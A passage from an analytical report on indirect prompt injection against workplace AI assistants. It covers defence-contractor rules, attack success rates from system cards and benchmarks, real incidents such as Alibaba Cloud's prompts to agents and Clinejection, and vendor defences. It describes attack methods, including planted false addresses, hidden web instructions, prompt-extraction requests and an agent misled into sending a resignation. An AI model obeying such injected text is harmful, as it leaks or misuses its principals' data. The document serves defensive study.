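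| Controls on where CUI may flow, and blocking of outgoing traffic by default | Could stop the theft if they cover every route the assistant can use |
| Monitoring and audit logs | Could reveal the theft if they record what the assistant read and sent |
| Periodic risk assessment | Could lead the company to find the weakness in advance |

The requirements that do not stop this attack still matter against others. Without login checks, an attacker could open the drawings directly instead of going through the assistant. But the machine shop is a legitimate sender and its report arrives through an approved channel, so the attack has already passed the checks that take up much of a security budget.

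The requirement to control the flow of CUI is the most useful of the 110 in this case. A contractor can meet much of it with a firewall that blocks unapproved destinations. That firewall might stop an image request from the engineer's browser, unless the request goes to a permitted server that forwards it, as in EchoLeak. If the vendor's servers sent the request, as they did in ReLeak's saved-file attack, it would not pass through the contractor's firewall.

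The contractor therefore depends on the vendor's controls. FedRAMP Moderate also requires vendors to control information flow, and assessors carry out penetration tests. But an assessor can confirm that a filter exists and works on ordinary traffic without testing it against a model that is following an attacker's instructions. So although a FedRAMP authorisation is good evidence of how a vendor runs its service, it is weak evidence of how the assistant will respond to a report containing such instructions.

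Least privilege is more dependable because it does not require anyone to recognise the attack. If the engineer works on one antenna, the assistant does not need to search drawings for the rest of the radar. SP 800-171 requires least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf, which gives a contractor a good argument for restricting the assistant more tightly than the engineer. However, the standard does not explicitly require that an assistant summarising one report have access only to that report, so an assessor might accept an assistant with all of the engineer's permissions.

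### Reporting within 72 hours

If the engineer's company discovers the attack at 4 p.m. on a Friday, it must report by 4 p.m. on Monday. Under HIPAA, a hospital would have up to 60 days to write to its patients.

The defence clause also requires companies to report some incidents in which no theft is confirmed. Its definition of a "cyber incident" includes actions through computer networks that have a potentially adverse effect on a system or the information in it. An injected instruction that made the assistant search for drawings could be reportable even if a filter blocked the image. The clause doesn't mention prompt injection, and a company's lawyers might dispute that reading, particularly if the assistant ignored the instruction.

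The company must investigate which computers, accounts and data the incident affected. It must submit any malicious software it finds and isolates, though here the attack is a paragraph of text in a report. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon wants them. A contractor can copy its own laptop but not Microsoft's servers, so the clause extends the duty to preserve evidence to cloud providers. As at a hospital, the most useful evidence would be a record of what the assistant read and sent, and it would help a contractor to find out before an incident whether its vendor keeps one.

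### Rules written for AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts through which federal agencies buy commercial products, has proposed a clause for language models. Industry objected strongly to the first draft, released in March 2026. The June 17 revision would apply when a language model processes government data under a GSA contract.

According to PubK Group, the government would own its data, and vendors could not use it to train models or for other commercial purposes. Vendors would also have to restrict access to the data and report incidents within 72 hours. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would pass down to the companies that develop, operate, integrate or provide the model, including some with no direct government contract. This would be a significant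 change for a start-up that resells another company's model, because each company in the chain would have defined duties.

The clause makes an exception for AI embedded in common commercial products, according to PilieroMazza. Some office assistants are features of such products, so a broad exception could leave out some of the tools most likely to read a stranger's document. The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Most of the clause's duties concern what vendors may do with government data, and a vendor could meet all of those and still supply an assistant that follows a hidden instruction.

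In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems that covers a list of threats, including prompt injection. Section 1513 separately requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys. The department must build on existing schemes such as CMMC and write the framework into its purchasing rules. These duties fall on the department, so a contractor is bound only when the resulting requirements appear in its contracts. The suspension of CMMC's second phase complicates the plan because CMMC is now under review.

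In August 2025 NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including assistants based on language models, single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for evidence on securing agents, and named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. An overlay could specify how a contractor should apply least privilege to an agent that reads outside email, which SP 800-171 does not. It would only be guidance unless a contract or regulation made it compulsory.

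### When poor security becomes a false claim

A contractor that breaks these rules can lose the contract or its eligibility for new ones. It may also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The act covers reckless statements as well as deliberate lies. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

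In one such case, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. It admitted that from 2018 to 2022 it had used another company to host its email in the cloud without ensuring that the host met requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. It had also reported a score of 104 for its compliance with SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it did not update the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The whistleblower's share was $851,000.

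The case did not involve AI, but a contractor could repeat the mistake by connecting an unauthorised assistant to a mailbox that contains CUI. If a manager knows about the connection and still affirms that the company complies, the government could bring a case even if no prompt injection had succeeded. A contractor whose authorised assistant leaks a drawing has to report the incident and may have breached its contract, but the leak alone does not make its earlier statements false.

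## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

In its risk analysis, a hospital has to estimate how likely an attack is to work. The main evidence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Some testers divide successful attempts by all attempts, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

Measuring success per attempt and per scenario can give very different results. Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition, run by the security testing company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. Just 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 percent).

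Both rates also depend on what the tool does, which safeguards are on, how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker learns from failures.

### One model, rates from zero to 91 percent

AI developers publish test results for a new model in a system card. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) both include results for Opus 5. All the rates below are for Opus 5 with "thinking" on, which means it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

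| Task | Attacker | Extra safeguards | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing (July) | Professional testers' attacks, 10 tries per scenario | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browsing (July) | The same | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Operating a computer screen (September) | Shade, 200 tries per scenario | None | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding (September) | Shade, 200 tries per scenario | None | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
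| Coding (September) | The same | Probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding (September) | A stronger Shade, 200 tries per scenario | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding (September) | The same | Probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, improves its attacks through practice. Probes check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

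Safeguards made the largest difference for Opus 4.8, the previous model. In the July browser test, 31.5 percent of attempts against it worked without safeguards, and testers broke 81 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, one of 1,290 attempts worked (0.08 percent). The quality of the safeguards matters too. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its old safeguards cut the success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while an improved set cut it to 1.4 percent.

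The choice of attacker mattered even more in the coding test. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test "highly permissive" because Shade had been trained on the same scenarios, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have. Still, the older version's results alone would have made Opus 5 seem far harder to attack than it was.

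Attack success rates on one kind of task are a poor predictor of rates on another. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82 percent of attempts against agents that call tools such as email, 3.13 percent against agents that operate a screen, and 2.51 percent against coding agents. In a later Gray Swan test of Fable 5.1, screen operation was the weakest area, at 4.1 percent after 15 attempts, and no attack on tool use succeeded. For an employer buying a mail assistant, a good coding score is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will resist attacks.

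A safeguard against cybersecurity risks can make prompt injection more likely to succeed. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a possible cybersecurity risk, they pass the request from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came through a response from Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate matters more to customers because their requests are passed to the older model in the same way.

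### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times as dangerous

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Gray Swan built a test called the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from attacks that people had submitted to its competitions. The version in the July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. For 15 attempts the formula gives:

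1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 percent

The reported figure was 2.0 percent. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15 percent would still give 2.2 percent. The gap is wider for weaker models and longer series of attempts, as it was in the older Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
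|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If 96 of 100 scenarios were impossible to break and the other four broke in 5 percent of attempts, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2 percent, the same as for Opus 5. After 15 attempts, each of the four weak scenarios would have a 54 percent chance of having broken, so the average over all 100 would be 2.1 percent, close to the reported figure. Further attempts would add little to the average, because most of them would go into scenarios that never break.

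This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who targets one of the four weak scenarios is more likely than not to succeed within 15 tries.

Successful attacks are also reusable. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on nine models. The low success rate for first attempts therefore does not apply to an attacker who has already found or bought a working attack.

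### What a low rate means for a busy mailbox

Suppose a hospital's AI assistants read 5,000 outside messages a day, and one in 1,000 contains a competent attack. The hospital then receives five attacks a day, or 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. The success rate applies only to these attacks, so the hospital can expect 2.5 thefts a year at a rate of 0.2 percent and 25 at 2 percent. The one-in-1,000 share is invented, and it affects the result as much as the success rate does.

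These successes would probably cluster in time, just as they would cluster among employees who receive the same email. The hospital might have no successful attacks for years and then dozens in a week, after someone finds wording that works and others copy it. A year without a successful attack is therefore only weak evidence that the next year will also have none.

The real figure is probably lower than this calculation suggests, because an outsider who emails a hospital knows much less about the target than a competition participant does. A successful injection might also delete a file or hide a message instead of stealing data. Still, Dziemian and colleagues argue that low success rates matter when agents read thousands of outside inputs a day.

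### What Anthropic's figures leave out

Anthropic's browser tests compare models without safeguards to models with both probes and auto mode. Many Claude Cowork customers use neither configuration, because Cowork always runs probes but customers can work without auto mode. The tests don't cover probes alone, but for Opus 5 the attack success rate in that configuration is presumably between zero and 3.70 percent.

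Zero successes in 129 scenarios also does not prove that attacks never succeed. A tool that fails against 2.3 percent of possible attacks would still pass a random sample of 129 about one time in twenty, and these scenarios were not a random sample. For the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models. No attack on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 worked with auto mode on, but attackers who had practised on those models might have done better.

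Earlier system cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. The July card has no such results because Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card.

The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some tests of the newest Claude models "without thinking" when thinking was on. The July card gave Opus 5 an attack success rate of 0.39 percent for operating a screen without thinking, and the corrected test gave 3.57 percent. Some of that increase may come from passing requests to older models, which the September tests included for the first time.

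Anthropic has at least published enough detail for others to find these gaps. VentureBeat described an outside test in which attempts to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at first and 78.5 percent over longer conversations. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. The test measured jailbreaks of an older model, so it does not show how well OpenAI's current models resist hidden instructions in email.

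### FrontierBreach: attacks during office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark, with results from November 2026, covers newer models from several developers. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing collection called GDPval, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on those its researchers had found in real products. An attack might aim to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. These tasks resemble employees' work more closely than a short test with one email and one tool does.

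Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases. The leaderboard gives rates for five attempts, with a 95 percent margin of error:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
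| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The leaderboard does not include OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which may not score the same as GPT-6 Astra. The margins of error are wide enough that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could be equally resistant. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is less likely to be due to chance.

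A newer version is not always safer. The attack success rate fell from 33.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4 to 33.3 percent between two versions of xAI's Grok. But Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the earlier Kimi K3, which had a rate of 31.4 percent. An employer whose vendor changes the model behind an assistant could end up with a more vulnerable one without noticing.

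### Why Opus 5 scores 2.0 percent on one test and 10.0 percent on another

The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0 percent on Gray Swan's benchmark in July and 10.0 percent on PromptArmor's FrontierBreach in November. The number of attempts does not explain the higher rate, because PromptArmor allowed only five and Gray Swan allowed 15.

The age of the attacks probably explains part of the gap. Gray Swan's July version used attacks from the first quarter of 2026. When Gray Swan added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose to 4.8 percent. The newer test also passed some requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that this did not make Claude models less resistant on the benchmark. PromptArmor's margin of error extends down to 5.8 percent, so newer attacks alone closed much of the gap.

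Gray Swan and PromptArmor also selected their attacks differently. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, which favours general techniques that developers are likely to have seen and trained against. PromptArmor designed its attacks to succeed against the strongest models, and describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark to break Gemini 4 Carbon. FrontierBreach's long office tasks may also give an attacker more opportunities, since an agent that reads a dozen files has to handle each one safely.

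The model settings also differed, with PromptArmor running every model at medium effort and Gray Swan using extended thinking. It is unclear whether thinking makes attacks more or less likely to succeed. It seemed to help Kimi K2 resist them in the competition study, but in Anthropic's July browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 worked 31.5 percent of the time with thinking and 17.8 percent without it.

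The 2.0 and 10.0 percent rates for Opus 5 each come from a particular set of attacks on particular tasks, so neither is a general rate for the model. Attacks on a hospital's own mail and tools would succeed at a different rate.

### AgentRedBench: when the request leaves room for interpretation

Success rates were also high in *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), which tested agents with access to simulated versions of 24 business software services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each of 215 scenarios, a second AI model wrote a new attack and had up to five tries, adjusting the text after each failure. Across the eight models tested, success rates ranged from 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. All eight are older than the models at the top of PromptArmor's list.

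The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner, but does not give the owner's address. A note planted in the record supplies a false one, so the agent follows the user's request but sends the summary to the attacker. The note does not tell the agent to ignore previous instructions, a tactic that current models have learned to resist fairly well.

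Clear limits in the request were very effective against some attacks. When the user named the one field the agent should update, attempts to make it change other fields succeeded no more than 2 percent of the time on any model. Such limits would not have protected the email summary, because there the attacker changed a detail the user had left open.

The headline rates are inflated because Dingeto and Leeney began with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack had worked, at least partly, against Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's final rate was 79.5 percent, or about 171 of the 215 scenarios, but 171 successes would be only about 10 percent of the original pool. The rates also include partial successes, such as an attack that changed the agent's actions without fully achieving the attacker's goal. Dingeto and Leeney put more weight on the ranking of the models than on the percentages.

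About 65 percent of the successful attacks worked on the first try. In a smaller comparison of 96 cases, allowing retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points. Letting the attacker learn from failures added another 8.3 points, but that increase could be due to chance with so few cases.

Another 50 scenarios used two services, so that text planted in one could affect what the agent did in the other. Attacks on Haiku succeeded in 68 percent of them. When an organisation connects its assistant to both a mailbox and a customer database, a restriction on one may not cover instructions that arrive through the other.

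### Is the problem nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited the model's record of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other test scores.

There is good evidence that attacks succeed less often against newer models. In the July browser test, the success rate without extra safeguards fell from 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 percent for Opus 5. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1, 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. An attacker using known techniques against the best current models will usually fail.

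A fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, so a good result doesn't show that prompt injection is solved. Anthropic warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have defeated defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. With Opus 5, for example, the July card reported that an older version of Shade broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios, and two months later a stronger version broke all 40.

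That result rules out the claim that Opus 5 itself can reliably tell an attacker's instructions from a user's. It does not prove that the browser protections would fail, because Anthropic reported results for the stronger Shade only on coding tasks, and only with probes, not with the classifier that auto mode adds. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

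The attacks that still work, such as the false address in AgentRedBench and the emails in ReLeak, tend to look like ordinary business. A test made up mostly of crude commands would miss this weakness.

Almost everyone who publishes attack success rates has a commercial interest in them. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, and Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, which made a guard model that their paper tests. High success rates help both companies. Gray Swan sells attack testing, and AI developers helped design and sponsor its competition. Anthropic benefits from low rates because it sells the models that do best in its own system cards.

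Comparisons between models are more trustworthy when testers with different interests agree. Gray Swan's July benchmark and PromptArmor's FrontierBreach measured different attack success rates, but both found Opus 5 much harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in Gray Swan's test, and 10.0 and 33.3 percent, respectively, in PromptArmor's.

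## Has data been stolen this way in real attacks?

As of early December 2026, the public record contained no confirmed theft of patient records or controlled unclassified information (CUI) through indirect prompt injection. But people have planted instructions for AI agents on live websites, and in at least one case a thief used such instructions to steal a software company's credentials. Outsiders have also taken a great deal of data from AI suppliers, mostly by more ordinary means such as stolen credentials and flaws in server software.

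Most of the evidence about workplace assistants comes from researchers. They demonstrated EchoLeak, ReLeak and the attacks on Notion AI and Superhuman by testing the products themselves, and reported their findings to the vendors. These demonstrations prove that a particular product could leak data, but not that a criminal has found the same route or chosen to use it.

### Hidden instructions on live pages and in live mail

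Instructions found on live systems are stronger evidence, because they mean someone other than a researcher is trying the technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Criminals may prefer payments to stolen records, which earn nothing until someone buys them or pays to keep them private. Attackers could use the same technique to steal files, but only through an agent with access to files worth stealing.

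In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers reported finding similar text in ordinary email. The AI-related links they saw in email traffic over 60 days contained more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Clicking one of these links opened an assistant with the prompt already filled in, much as SearchLeak did. The companies wanted favourable recommendations rather than data, but a thief could use the same delivery method.

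### Alibaba Cloud's requests to AI agents

In the first week of December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted using prompt injection to ask for data. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had an AI agent running the company's official command-line tool, a program that controls cloud services through typed commands. After about an hour, calls to several services began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of these calls returned 7,153 bytes of text with instructions for the agent. The instructions called for information that the developer's queries did not require: the computer's login name and public IP address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, available tools and current instructions.

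Alibaba Cloud said on December 2 that the text was a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of calls. It promised to stop sending such requests as prompts. A high call rate does not fully explain the behaviour, because the developer later got the same response to a single call, as long as it carried the official tool's exact identifying string. The developer ran these tests on one computer, and another forum member could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company has admitted that the text was its own.

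Nobody has shown that the prompts obtained any data. The developer sent nothing back, and Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether other agents did. If a defence contractor's agent had complied, it could have revealed where the company kept its code and how the company restricted the agent, which would help someone plan a later attack. A filter that trusts known suppliers would not have blocked the prompts, because the developer confirmed that the response came from a server with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain.

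### Criminal tools and a theft of credentials

Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents by August 2026. Ready-made tools could let people with little skill attempt attacks that previously required a researcher's knowledge. Their development is evidence of criminals' intent, but it doesn't establish that the tools work against current assistants or that anyone has lost data to them.

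In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed a second AI agent on users' computers. Cline's developers had been using an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could submit. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, had shown that instructions in a report's title could lead, after several more steps, to the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan wrote that another person had found the demonstration and used it against the company.

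The Cline attacker stole a software credential, not patient or government data, and the agent involved was sorting bug reports rather than reading an employee's mail. Still, the attack came about a week after Khan published the details, so publishing a flaw before all affected credentials are replaced can be dangerous.

### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new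 element of the attack.

"Hijacking" could mean that planted text misled the tool's model, which would be prompt injection. It could also mean that the thieves took over an employee's account, or the server that ran the tool, and gave the tool orders directly. The sham interviews fit either explanation, since an interviewer can send a candidate malicious software as easily as a document with hidden text. This evidence doesn't confirm that the Binance case involved prompt injection, and the thieves were after cryptocurrency rather than records.

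### Stolen tokens and breached suppliers

Thieves have had more success with access tokens, which are stored credentials that let one service act in another without the user's password. Connectors often rely on these tokens, so an AI tool's supplier may hold them for many customers' databases.

In 2025, an intruder stole such tokens from Salesloft, which sells a website chat agent called Drift. Salesloft said the intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other software. Google's security researchers reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the intruder used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18 to export records from customers' Salesforce databases. The intruder then searched those records for passwords and keys.

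The theft reached hundreds of companies, and it didn't require misleading a model or waiting for an employee to ask a question.

A coding agent's mistake, rather than prompt injection, exposed customers' prompts at an AI vendor in 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a statement by Together AI, which runs models for other companies. One of its AI coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. An outsider used the credential to download prompts that the company had collected for testing, mainly on four days in June and July, and kept in a private store.

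Such breaches can also affect people who use ordinary office tools. In November, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that Fireworks AI's second security incident had exposed some conversations with Notion AI. Many of Notion's users had probably never heard of Fireworks AI.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes another breach that month, which began with a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, as well as chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents. On November 8 the intruder could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including some in the service's confidential mode.

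A malicious browser extension with permission to read web pages can copy both what an employee types into a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. In *8 Million Users' AI Conversations Sold for Profit by "Privacy" Extensions* (2025), Koi Security found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users, was collecting conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and other assistants. The AI vendor would be unlikely to notice this, because the copying happens inside the employee's browser.

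### Two million prompts with traceable keys

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos looked for thefts that AI suppliers had missed. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so an attempt to log in with one meant that someone had read the prompt, and the researchers could tell which one.

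The keys exposed thefts at three companies that host AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest theft dated from mid-July and that none of the companies knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tested some of the keys within hours. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the companies were processing them alongside the test prompts.

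Other prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Dragos found a marketplace that sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and that a reseller there could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models. They opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider should not routinely store the text.

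Dragos did not name the lab. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, later acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. It said it had found no sign that the prompts or responses themselves had reached third parties.

OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many model hosts, removed three hosts after the findings. The company says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that hosts offer for particular models. Some of those removals were precautionary, and the researchers found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

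None of these leaks involved prompt injection, so the study gives no estimate of how common such attacks are. It also could detect only people or systems that used the keys or opened the links, so it would have missed a thief who copied patients' diagnoses but did neither.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

None of the three breached hosts noticed an outsider copying their customers' requests. A hospital could easily miss a successful prompt injection too, since its own logs may not record what the model read and it can't check the vendor's logs. Microsoft's customers, for example, had to rely on the company's statement that nobody had used EchoLeak in a real attack.

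Some flaws also never receive a CVE number, the public identifier organisations use to refer to a specific flaw. A vendor that considers the behaviour intended, as Slack at first did, has little reason to request one. Even when a CVE number is assigned, it does not show whether anyone has used the flaw to steal data.

Breach notices are a poor way to identify these thefts. HHS's public list of large health breaches uses broad types such as "Hacking/IT Incident" and "Unauthorized Access/Disclosure", so a theft by prompt injection could appear in the same category as one that began with a stolen password. Some companies publish nothing. OpenRouter noted that not every provider affected by the Dragos findings had posted publicly.

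A calculation with invented figures shows how many thefts could go unreported. Suppose that victims notice half of all thefts by prompt injection, trace a fifth of those to the correct cause, and publish the cause in half of the cases they trace. The chance that any one theft leads to a public report is then:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percent

If the thefts are independent, the chance that *n* thefts produce no reports is 0.95^*n*. The table shows this chance and what it would be if only 0.5 percent of thefts became public.

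| Actual thefts | Chance of no reports if 5% become public | Chance of no reports if 0.5% become public |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 60 | 5% | 74% |
| 600 | Almost zero | 5% |

The lack of reports therefore makes thousands of thefts unlikely unless almost none become public, but it is compatible with dozens.

### Why such theft is probably still rare

Criminals who can already get in with stolen credentials have little reason to switch to prompt injection. The Salesloft thief could export entire databases, while someone who sends a hostile email to a Copilot user has to wait for the user to ask a suitable question and then hope that the model follows the email's instructions. The best current models resist most known injection techniques, and an attacker usually can't see why an attempt failed.

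Most of the instructions found on live systems also had purposes other than stealing data. Those on the websites Zscaler found were meant to obtain payments, the companies in Microsoft's study wanted to be recommended, and Alibaba Cloud said it was trying to detect abuse. If many criminals were using prompt injection to steal office records, researchers who examine web pages and email would probably have found more text written for that purpose. This is only moderate evidence against widespread theft, because a well-disguised request looks like normal business mail, and a targeted attack might involve a single message.

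Criminals who steal health records often demand a ransom or offer the records for sale, which can alert the hospital even if its logs are poor. If a series of such thefts had no other explanation, investigators would eventually examine the AI assistant. A foreign intelligence service that steals radar drawings has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring for a defence contractor than for a hospital.

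## Which defences can vendors build in?

A vendor can make a model less likely to follow hidden instructions by training it, marking text from outsiders, or scanning that text before the model reads it. These measures make theft less likely but don't rule it out. A vendor can also add ordinary software around the model that blocks certain actions regardless of what the model outputs. This software can make some thefts impossible, but it also stops the assistant from doing some of the work employees want.

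### Training, marking and scanning

Vendors can train the model itself to resist injections. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for recognising them and refusing to comply. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in its browser agent. In one test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, this attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but it sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI then trained the next version against such attacks.

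Training a model to resist prompt injection takes no features away from the customer, but it may not protect against attacks unlike the training examples. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely mostly on the model memorising what attacks look like. In their account, a model that could identify where a piece of text came from would be better protected, however the attack was worded.

Marking changes the text a model receives without changing the model. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating instructions from data through the structure of the prompt and the encoding of the input. For example, software might put a stranger's email between special tags and tell the model that everything inside them is data. David C writes that even simple tags can make injection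 harder. Marking is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows the marks, and a passage's style can influence the model more than its label does.

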